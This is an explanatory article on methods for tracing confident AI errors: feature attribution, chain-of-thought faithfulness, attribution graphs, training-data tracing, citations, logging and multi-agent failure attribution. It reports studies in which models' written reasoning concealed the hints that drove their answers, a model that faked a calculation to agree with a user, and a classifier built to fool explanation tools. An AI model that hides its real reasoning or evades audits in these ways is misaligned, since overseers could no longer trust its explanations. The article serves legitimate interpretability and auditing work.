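Someone who catches a confident error can look for several kinds of explanation, and even professionals mix them up. The popular tools LIME and SHAP score parts of the input, such as a patient's age or a word in a question. They do not identify the training examples behind a prediction. Yet in Help Net Security's *AI got it wrong with high confidence. Now what?*, Christian Debes, who heads data analytics and AI at the firm SPRYFOX, describes them as ways to trace an error back to the data points that caused it. Because these explanations answer different questions, an investigator has to decide what to ask before choosing a method.

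| Question | Method | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of the input mattered? | LIME, Shapley values | The ability to run the model on altered inputs |
| What reasons does the model give? | Self-explanations, written reasoning | The model's text |
| What happened inside the network? | Attribution graphs and related tools | The network's internal activity |
| Which training examples contributed? | Influence functions, text matching | The training data, and for influence functions the model's weights |
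| Which source supports the answer? | Citations | The cited documents |

### Which parts of the input mattered

Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). To explain one prediction, LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting words or greying out patches of an image, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most. The weights in the sum show which parts of the input pushed the model's score up or down.

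The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. It labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf, and LIME highlighted the snow. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of the classifier's predictions, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw the explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The explanation showed why the model gave the wrong answer, and it helped that snow is a cue anyone can see and name.

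Shapley values come from a 1953 paper by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley on how to divide a team's earnings fairly among its members. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted them to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP. The "earnings" are the difference between the model's score for this input and its average score, and the "members" are the input's features. The contribution of feature *i* is

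$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where *F* is the set of all features and *v*(*S*) is the score when the model has only the features in *S*. The formula adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the score changes when feature *i* arrives.

Suppose a bank's fraud detector gives an average payment a score of 0.20. A new device alone raises the score to 0.50, an unusually large amount alone raises it to 0.40, and the two together raise it to 0.95.

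| Order | Contribution of A | Contribution of B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 |
| B first, then A | 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 | 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 |
| Average | 0.425 | 0.325 |

The two averages add up to 0.75, exactly the distance from 0.20 to 0.95. Suppose the customer had just bought a new phone and used it to pay for a holiday. The payment was legitimate, and the score of 0.95 was a confident error. If a thief had made the same payment, the contributions would have been the same. The contributions explain the score, but they don't show whether it is correct. A bank employee who knows about the new phone can use them to find the mistake, but she has to recognize for herself that the score is wrong.

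The contributions don't show what would have changed the outcome, either. Without A, the score would have fallen by 0.55, to 0.40, rather than by the 0.425 attributed to A. The software must also simulate a "missing" feature, usually by filling in values from other customers, which can create combinations that never occur in reality.

Some explanation methods fail more basic tests. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. They replaced the trained network's weights with random numbers, which erased what it had learned. The highlights from some methods, such as Guided Backpropagation, barely changed, so they depended little on what the network had learned. Other methods passed the test. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues exploited a different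 weakness. LIME and SHAP explain a decision by testing the model on altered inputs, which often look unlike real data. The team therefore built a classifier that decided by race when given a real person's record and by an irrelevant feature when given an altered one. The explanations often pointed to the irrelevant feature and hid the role of race.

Later work found problems even when nobody is trying to deceive. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024), Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques and colleagues proved that methods like SHAP, whose contributions add up to the score, can be no better than random guessing at predicting how a sufficiently flexible model's score will respond when a feature changes. The same year, Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva published examples of small classifiers for which Shapley values rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. LIME and SHAP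 are still useful for suggesting a cause. An investigator can then test it by changing the suspected feature in a realistic way and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues found that this often works better than the more elaborate methods.

### What the model writes about its own answer

A language model can explain its answer in words, but the explanation may describe a process that never took place. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. Inside the network, however, one pathway had estimated that the sum was near 92, another had worked out that it must end in 5, and the two combined to give 95. According to the researchers, a model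 learns to describe arithmetic by imitating descriptions in its training text, and learns to do arithmetic separately.

Nobody knows the true cause of most answers, so nobody can check the model's explanation against it. Researchers get around this by introducing a known cause. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as the opinion of a supposed expert. When a hint changed the answer, they checked whether the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. The chains that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward models for exploiting hints, the models mentioned the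 hints less than 2 percent of the time in most settings.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 open models, with 498 questions and 41,832 model runs. Every hint pointed to a wrong option, so any switch to that option was an error with a known cause. The main analysis included 10,276 such errors. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether each chain of thought showed that the answer depended on the hint. A second procedure searched each chain for telltale words, such as "professor", and passed only the remaining cases to a panel of three other models.

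| Planted hint | Errors | Acknowledged, by the judge | Acknowledged, by the word search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
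| All | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

By the judge's count, 3,115 of the errors came with reasoning that did not acknowledge their cause. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. The result also depends heavily on how acknowledgement is defined. For example, nearly all chains counted as acknowledging the professor under the word search, but only about half made clear that the answer rested on his opinion.

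The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 percent, almost twice the figure in Anthropic's test. Young suggests that the gap comes from more explicit hints, a possibly updated model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. So none of these percentages is a fixed property of a model. The hints were also easy for a reader to recognise, whereas the causes of ordinary errors may have no obvious wording to look for.

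Many users see only the final answer. A simpler keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 percent and zero.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it on standard benchmarks. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to a question and its reverse. If it answers "yes" to both "Is river X longer than river Y?" and "Is river Y longer than river X?", at least one of its supporting arguments must be unsound, even if both look sensible. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

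Written reasoning can still help an investigator. OpenAI's Bowen Baker and colleagues argued in 2025 that a chain of thought can be informative enough for monitoring even if it leaves things out. If the tax assistant's reasoning contains the phrase "since the client files online", and the client files on paper, the investigator has a lead. She can test it by correcting that phrase and letting the model continue. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic ran similar tests in 2023, cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes to see whether the answers changed. The effect varied widely from task to task. But if the reasoning doesn't mention a suspected cause, the investigator can't rule that cause out.

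### What happened inside the network

Lindsey and colleagues found the two pathways for 36 + 59 with attribution graphs, which map the steps between a prompt and the model's next token. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, that uses 30 million "features" to imitate part of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or rhyming words.

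For a given prompt, the software builds a graph of how strongly each active feature influences the others and the output. It adds "error nodes" for whatever the imitation of Claude fails to reproduce, and removes the weakest connections. Researchers then label the remaining features and group those with similar meanings. Since the graph describes the imitation, it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers suppress or strengthen features in Claude itself and check whether the output changes as predicted.

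They used this method to study invented answers. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features produced this refusal. These features seem to be active by default when a user asks the assistant something, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers activated the "known" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

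This mechanism can misfire. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the "known" features were active, presumably because Karpathy's name appeared often in the training data, though they were weaker than for Jordan. These features held back the "can't answer" features even though the model could not reliably name one of his papers. When the researchers suppressed the "known" features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The researchers therefore had evidence from inside the model of what caused this one error, and an experiment to support it.

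The evidence is stronger for why the model answered than for why it gave that title, which the researchers describe as a reasonable guess for someone known for deep learning. The researchers also had to change the features' activity by much more than its normal level, and some experiments had unexpected results. For example, activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The researchers conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

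Attribution graphs can also show that a model's written reasoning is false. In another test, a user asked for help with a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. The model's written steps looked like an ordinary calculation and gave the cosine as 0.8. The graph showed that the model got this number by dividing the user's 4 by 5, with no sign that it had calculated a cosine. The true value is about 0.76 if 23,423 is in radians and 0.92 if it is in degrees.

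The researchers estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successful cases, and even those capture only a small part of what the model did. The original method also treated what the attention heads did as fixed, so it could not explain why the model drew on one word rather than another.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) partly filled this gap. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the old graph showed only that "B" in the question had led to "B" in the answer. The new graph showed that attention heads had picked out the option on which a "correct answer" feature was active. Altering that feature for different options confirmed its role. If the answer were wrong, an investigator would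 still have to find out why the feature was active on the wrong option.

### How much the newer tools explain

Researchers can now roughly measure how complete such graphs are. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) improved the training of transcoders by having the software set the number of features used in each layer. They tested the result on the 8-billion-parameter base model of Qwen3, computing two scores on 100 prompts. The completeness score, 0.902, is the average share of the influence on each step that comes from identifiable sources rather than error nodes. The replacement score, 0.617, is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that never passes through an error node.

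The second score is lower because gaps accumulate along a path. If 90.2 percent of the influence were identifiable at each of five steps, only about 60 percent would be identifiable along the whole path. The older recipe scored 0.589, so the improvement is modest. A person must still interpret the features, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends the graphs to models that process images, leaves that interpretation to human experts. Zhuo and colleagues kept only prompts for which the model predicted the right token, so their scores don't show how well the graphs cover wrong answers.

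Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) presents the Jacobian lens, a tool that produces words instead of graphs. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word later. When Claude completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. The lens could therefore expose a wrong intermediate step when a question takes several. But Anthropic reports that these patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity and play no part in recalling simple facts, so the lens would probably not reveal a wrongly remembered tax deadline.

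Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, turn a model's internal activity into readable descriptions. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), presents this as a remedy for earlier tools whose output takes skill to interpret. In some cases, editing the descriptions changed what the model produced, which suggests that they captured something real. But the descriptions, like a model's own account, can read well and still contain false claims. They also vary with the layer examined. The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* points out both problems and recommends independent checks before anyone treats the descriptions as audit findings.

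### Which training data contributed

If the tax assistant learned "31 January" from its training text, an investigator might want to find the pages responsible. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate how an answer's probability would change if one training example counted slightly more. For a training example *z*, a question *x* and an answer *y*, the influence is

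$$I(z) = \nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \log p(z)$$

where θ stands for the model's weights. The last factor is the direction in which *z* pulls the weights. The matrix *H* describes how sharply the training penalty curves around the current weights, and its inverse turns the pull into an estimated shift. The first factor translates the shift into a change in the log-probability of the answer. A positive result means that more emphasis on *z* would make the answer more likely.

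For a model with 7 billion parameters, *H* has 49 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Roger Grosse, Juhan Bae and colleagues at Anthropic did so for models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). In small models, the most influential training passages mainly shared words with the prompt, while in larger ones they were more often related by theme. Influence was usually spread over many passages, so it may not be possible to trace an error to a single one. Oddly, influence dropped to almost nothing when a passage mentioned the key phrases in the opposite order from the prompt.

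Influence functions also don't reliably predict what would happen if a developer deleted a page and trained the model again. Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that, for neural networks, they more closely estimate the effect of small adjustments to a model that has already been trained. Retraining a large model without one page would be extremely expensive, so nobody can routinely check the estimates that way.

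The passage that states a fact may also differ from the one the model learned it from. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Tyler Chang, Dheeraj Rajagopal and colleagues traced facts in an 8-billion-parameter model back to its training text. A keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact, while their influence method was better at finding passages that affected the model's prediction. An investigator who finds a page with the wrong deadline has therefore found a possible source of the error but hasn't shown that the page caused it.

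OLMoTrace, which Jiacheng Liu and colleagues at the research institute Ai2 released in 2025, looks for word-for-word matches between a model's answer and its training data, rather than estimating influence. It searches trillions of tokens within seconds, keeps the longest and most distinctive matches and displays documents that contain them. This can reveal that a model has repeated a strange claim from one web page. For "The deadline is 31 January", however, it would find many matches and no way to choose among them, and if the model had paraphrased its source, it might find none. Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the output. OLMoTrace also works only where the training data is open, as it is for Ai2's own OLMo models, so outsiders cannot use it to search the training data of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

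### Which source the answer cites

Citations are the explanation ordinary users see most often. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had people check the answers of four AI search services. The cited pages fully supported 51.5 percent of statements (citation recall), and 74.5 percent of citations supported the statement they were attached to (citation precision). The answers people found most useful tended to have less accurate citations.

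Newer systems have had similar problems. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that around 30 percent of individual statements in medical answers from GPT-4o with web search lacked support from the cited sources, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement. In March 2025, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify the source. The tools were wrong more than 60 percent of the time. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles but signalled doubt in only 15 of its replies, and it never declined to answer. All these figures concern products that have since been replaced, so they don't establish how often the assistants of late 2026 cite wrongly.

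Even a citation that supports a claim may not show where the model got it. A model can produce an answer from memory and then attach a page that agrees with it. Jonas Wallat, Maria Heuss and colleagues call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), and estimate that it affected up to 57 percent of the citations in their tests. For the tax adviser, this matters little as long as the page is current and gives the right date. An investigator tracing a wrong date can't assume that the model took it from the cited page, but she can remove the page, repeat the question and see whether the date changes.

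### Would it be better to use a model that needs no explanation?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks much of this effort is misplaced for high-stakes decisions. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation of a complex model cannot be completely faithful to it. If it were, it would compute the same thing as the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches the model in 90 percent of cases is wrong about the other 10 percent, and the user doesn't know which those are.

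Rudin also objects that many explanations leave out most of what matters. A highlighted image shows which parts of a picture a network used, but not how it used them. In one of her examples, the highlights for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" look almost the same on a photograph of a dog.

Her alternative is a model simple enough to read. For predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years, she presents these rules:

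- If the person is male and 18 to 20 years old, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

These rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US courts that can draw on more than 100 pieces of information. Rudin expects such results in general because, when data is noisy, many different models predict about equally well, and a large collection of good models is likely to include a simple one. If a clerical error gives a defendant three prior offences instead of one, the defendant can see at once from the rules whether it affected the prediction.

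Rudin's critics answer that this works for tables of meaningful numbers but not for text and images. No readable set of rules comes close to a neural network at answering open questions. For images, Rudin points to networks that classify a picture by comparing its parts with stored examples, finding for instance that a bird's head "looks like" the head of a known species. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that such a network can treat two image patches as similar when people see no resemblance, so its built-in explanation can also mislead.

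Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that doctors have long used treatments whose mechanisms nobody understood, because trials had shown that they worked. On this view, careful testing of an AI system protects patients better than an explanation does. But a trial measures how often the system is wrong, and a patient harmed by an error may still want to know why it happened.

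There is also evidence that seeing how a model works does not help people catch its errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Daniel Goldstein and colleagues, reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Participants who could see exactly how a simple model worked were better at predicting what it would do. But they were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, perhaps because the extra information distracted them.

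Rudin's argument is strongest for decisions such as credit and bail, which use few inputs and which the affected person may want to contest. It is less useful for a general assistant, though a developer can apply it to part of one. The tax assistant could use a language model to work out which return the client has to file, then take the deadline from a table that an employee maintains. If the date were wrong, the employee could find the faulty line. If the model had misread the question, that error would still be hard to explain, but the model would handle less of the task.

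### A class of errors and a single answer

Research has explained classes of errors more successfully than individual ones. The singleton argument of Kalai and colleagues explains why base models get rare birthdays wrong and puts a lower limit on how often they do. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations through a model's layers and reports a correlation of −0.863 between how coherently the model processes a question's context and how often it hallucinates. Such results help developers predict and reduce errors.

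General findings about model errors do not establish what happened in a given case, just as a high accident rate on wet roads does not prove that rain caused a particular crash. To explain a single answer, an investigator has to show that the suspected cause was present when the model answered and that removing it changes the answer. The Karpathy example comes close to meeting this standard, but it required a team with full access to the model, a transcoder with 30 million features, and a method that gives satisfying results for about one prompt in four.

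Even then, an explanation may cover only part of the answer. The commit-abstain circuit that Nguyen and colleagues identified helps explain why a model fails to write "I don't know", but not why it gives the particular answer it does. If the tax assistant had the same weakness, the adviser could learn why it answered at all without learning why it answered "January".

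## How is a confident error traced to its source?

Many confident errors have causes that an investigator can find without looking inside the network, such as an outdated document, a failed search or a badly written instruction. Take an invented case. A furniture shop's customer-service bot writes, "Yes, you can return assembled furniture within 60 days for a full refund." The shop has no such rule. It accepts returns only within 30 days and only if the furniture is still in its box. The customer assembles a sofa, dislikes it, and the shop refuses to take it back. (Air Canada lost a real dispute over a similar mistake in 2024.)

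The shop is the deployer. A software firm built the bot, and a third company provides the language model. When a customer asks a question, the bot searches a stored copy of the shop's help pages and adds the passages it finds to the model's input.

An ordinary program often stops with an error message at the point where it fails. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that a system built on a language model can fail silently and produce a wrong result. The refund bot's log would show a normal, completed conversation, so the investigator has to work backwards from the sentence about 60 days.

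### What must be on record

The chat transcript contains only the customer's messages and the bot's replies. The investigator also needs to know what else went into the model and what happened to its output before the customer saw it.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Model version, provider, date and time | Which model answered |
| Full system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) | Whether an instruction supplied the false rule |
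| User input, including earlier messages | Whether the customer had suggested the rule |
| Text of the retrieved documents, with their dates | Whether the correct page reached the model |
| Tool calls, with their inputs, results and any failures | Whether a lookup in another system went wrong |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature and random seed | How closely a rerun can match the original |
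| Raw output and any changes by filters | Whether other software altered the reply |
| Human edits and approvals | Whether an employee changed or approved the reply |

Investigators need a copy of the help page as the model saw it, not just a link, because the shop may have rewritten the page since. They also need the model's raw output, because other software may have changed the reply before the customer saw it. For example, the model might have written "usually within 60 days, but please check with the store", and a filter that shortens replies might have cut everything after the comma. The filter would then have made the model's mistake sound more certain.

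Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected most of these records for three AI systems by placing a small program between each system and its language model. The program copied every request, response and tool interaction without changing the system itself. The software firm could do the same for the refund bot, but it would still miss the model provider's choices. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that even honest providers alter outputs through undocumented settings, including default system prompts and repetition penalties.

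### From the saved reply to a tested fix

The investigator first copies the logs, the help pages, the bot's search index and the system prompt. If the shop corrects the page before she has done this, it may destroy the evidence.

She then sends the saved input to the same model version again, with the same settings. One rerun is weak evidence, so she does 20 and counts how often the false rule appears. Next she changes one part of the input at a time and repeats the runs. If the rule appears in 17 of 20 replies with an old help page in the input and in none of 20 without it, the page is very probably a cause. If she changed the page and the system prompt together, she could not tell which one mattered.

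The investigator can search the logs for other replies that mention 60 days to find out whether the error is isolated or systematic, and which customers the shop needs to send a correction. To find the faulty stage, the investigator checks the input and output of each stage and looks for the first one that received correct material and produced something wrong.

Finally, she makes the fix, repeats the original runs, and asks questions the bot used to answer correctly to check that the fix hasn't broken anything else. Even after 20 clean replies, the bot may still sometimes state the false rule. If it did so 14 percent of the time, it would have a 5 percent chance of producing 20 clean replies in a row. She would need about 300 clean replies to rule out a 1 percent error rate with the same confidence.

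Christian Debes of SPRYFOX described a similar order in his interview with Help Net Security. His team first asks whether the problem arose in training or when the model was in use. It then tests similar inputs, examines the model's calibration and leaves explanation methods until last. This order makes sense for the refund bot, because investigators can find an old help page without an attribution graph.

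### Why the same question can get a different answer

The rerun may give the correct refund rule even if the investigator has copied every setting she knows about. One reason is that most assistants choose their tokens partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Replies can vary even at a temperature of zero, where the model always takes the most probable token and should give the same reply every time. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that exact repeats at temperature zero produced distinct outputs in about 24 percent of runs with GPT-4o mini and 9 percent with Llama 3.1 8B. The outputs still shared most of their words, so many of the differences may not have changed the facts.

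Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this mainly to the way servers group requests. Computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, while 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. The customer's reply could therefore depend on how many other people were using the server at the time. Software can keep the order fixed, but LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 percent.

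*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) compared token probabilities across repeated runs of four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. It found that rounding noticeably changed probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 but had much less effect on those close to 0 or 1. If the model gave "60" a probability near 1, the error should therefore return in almost every rerun. If the error rarely returns, it was more likely a guess in confident wording. This is only a rule of thumb, particularly for models that reason at length, because small rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of thought (*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*).

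The provider may also have changed the model since the customer's chat. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses through which customers' software reaches a model, every hour for more than four months and detected 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. All but three of these changes affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be more stable because anyone can download the weights. Two of the providers declined to share details when asked about the changes, though one said that it made changes regularly.

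A dated model name doesn't guarantee that the configuration behind it has stayed the same. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) discusses endpoints that keep a label such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" while the configuration may change. Some providers return a "fingerprint", a code that identifies the configuration, with each reply. If the fingerprint has changed since the error, the investigator knows she is testing a different setup. But *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that fingerprints change frequently and that fixing the random seed does not make results fully reproducible.

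The saved reply is better evidence of what the customer read than any rerun. If the shop reruns the question and gets the correct rule, that doesn't show that the customer invented the promise, because an error that occurs in 5 percent of replies has a 36 percent chance of not appearing in 20 reruns. A rerun that reproduces the error shows that the current system can make it, but the cause in March might have been different, so the investigator also needs the saved input to check whether the suspected cause was present then.

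### Four possible causes of the false refund rule

The transcript would look the same whichever of these causes produced the error. The other records would look different.

| Cause | What the records show | What happens in reruns | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale document | The bot retrieved an old page with a 60-day rule | The error stops when the investigator removes the page | The shop, or the software firm if its stored copy was out of date |
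| Retrieval miss | A correct returns page exists, but the bot retrieved only pages about delivery | The error stops when she adds the returns page | Mainly the software firm |
| Model's invention | The input contains the correct page and no 60-day rule | The error still appears in some replies | The model provider, and the software firm through its choice of model and checks |
| System prompt | An instruction tells the bot to offer 60 days on all items | The error stops when she deletes the instruction | Whoever wrote the prompt |

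Dates can show who was responsible for an outdated page. Suppose the shop shortened the return period on 1 February and corrected its website that day, but the bot was still searching a copy made on 10 January. If the software firm had agreed to update the copy every night, the firm was responsible. If the shop had instead forgotten to correct the page, even an up-to-date copy would have contained the old return period.

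A retrieval miss usually involves a second failure. The pages about delivery didn't cover returns, so the model should have said it didn't know, but it invented a rule. Better search would fix this conversation, while a model that abstains when its documents lack the answer would also help with questions that no page covers. The software firm can work on the search and instruct the model to abstain, but the model provider has more influence over whether the model does so reliably.

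The system prompt may contribute to the error without containing the false rule. Suppose it says, "Reassure customers that returns are easy." The investigator runs the question 50 times with this sentence and gets the false rule 12 times, then runs it 50 times without the sentence and gets the rule twice. The sentence makes the error more likely, but the model sometimes makes it anyway. Both contributed, so naming only one as the cause would be incomplete.

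A confidence score would probably help least with the stale page, because the model would be copying a clear statement from a document it was supposed to rely on. The shop would have to check the document's date instead.

### Can software find the faulty step?

The refund bot has only a few stages, but the log of a multi-agent system can run to more than a hundred steps. In such a system, several agents (language models that can take actions such as searching the web or running code) share a task and pass results to one another. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could read such a log and identify the agent and the step at fault.

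They looked for the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ<sup>(*i*,*t*)</sup> be the same run after someone corrects the mistake of agent *i* at step *t*. The decisive step is then

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau)=1 \ \text{and}\ Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0\,\}$$

The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling them, or almost half an hour per failure. They were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their first labels and settled those by discussion.

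GPT-4o then searched each log in three ways: reading it all at once, reading it step by step until it found a mistake, and repeatedly choosing the half that seemed to contain the error. Reading everything at once was best for naming the agent, with 53.5 percent accuracy. Reading step by step was best for naming the step, but was only 14.2 percent accurate, compared with about 12 percent for random guessing. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods had close to zero accuracy in naming the step.

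The methods were more useful across all the failures of one system, where each correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error. A developer could use that to decide which agent to improve first, but not to explain a particular customer's case.

The results were poor partly because Who&When records what the agents wrote but not the inputs they received. Chen and colleagues judged that developers could not reliably find the fault in at least 21 percent of its cases, so they built a benchmark of 220 failures with full records. An automated investigator that could search these records identified the faulty step 30 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent with only the outputs. Letting it also rerun parts of the task to test possible explanations raised this to 33 percent.

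*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) improved the analysis with software that maps which earlier steps each step took information from, then traces suspicious steps backwards and forwards. In one failed run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. Another agent misread the table at step 16 and left out *Demon Slayer*, so the answer given at step 19 was five films instead of six. DeFA followed this chain and correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

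Newer models also do better without special software. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models from 2026 using only prompts. The models identified the faulty step in 43 to 52 percent of short Who&When logs and 25 to 39 percent of long ones.

| Study | Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
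| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When, GPT-4o, best method for each column | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | Own benchmark, outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues | Own benchmark, full records | 66% | 30% |
| Chen and colleagues | Own benchmark, full records and reruns | 67% | 33% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Short Who&When logs, GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Long Who&When logs, Claude Opus 4.8 | 79% | 39% |
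| Deng and colleagues | Who&When, DeFA | 72% | 53% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When Pro, DeFA | 85% | 80% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the studies used different models and selections of logs. Judging by their percentages, Zheng and colleagues tested only 28 long logs, so each log is worth 3.6 percentage points. The high figures in the last row are for Who&When Pro, whose 12,326 failures, according to *ReCast* (2026), come from successful runs into which researchers inserted an error. Such errors seem much easier to find than natural ones. With the same language model, reading the whole log at once found the right step in 18 percent of the Who&When failures and 70 percent of the Pro failures that Deng and colleagues used.

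Zheng and colleagues also found that the activations of small open models contain more information about the faulty step than their answers do. Answers from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 identified the faulty step in 13 percent of short logs, while a probe of its activations identified it in 48 percent. This resembles the gap Miao and Ungar found between a model's internal estimate of its accuracy and its stated confidence.

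Which error counts as decisive depends on the definition used, so better software won't settle the question. Suppose the shop adds a checking agent that must compare every reply with the current returns policy. The search agent retrieves the stale page, the writing agent copies the 60-day rule, and the checking agent approves the reply. Under the Who&When definition, the search agent is at fault, because its mistake came first and correcting it would have prevented the failure. Chen and colleagues would blame the checking agent, because the system could still have recovered until that agent approved the reply. Both answers are reasonable, but the complaint could go to a different team depending on the definition, or to a different company if the agents have different suppliers.

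### What teams and incident databases keep

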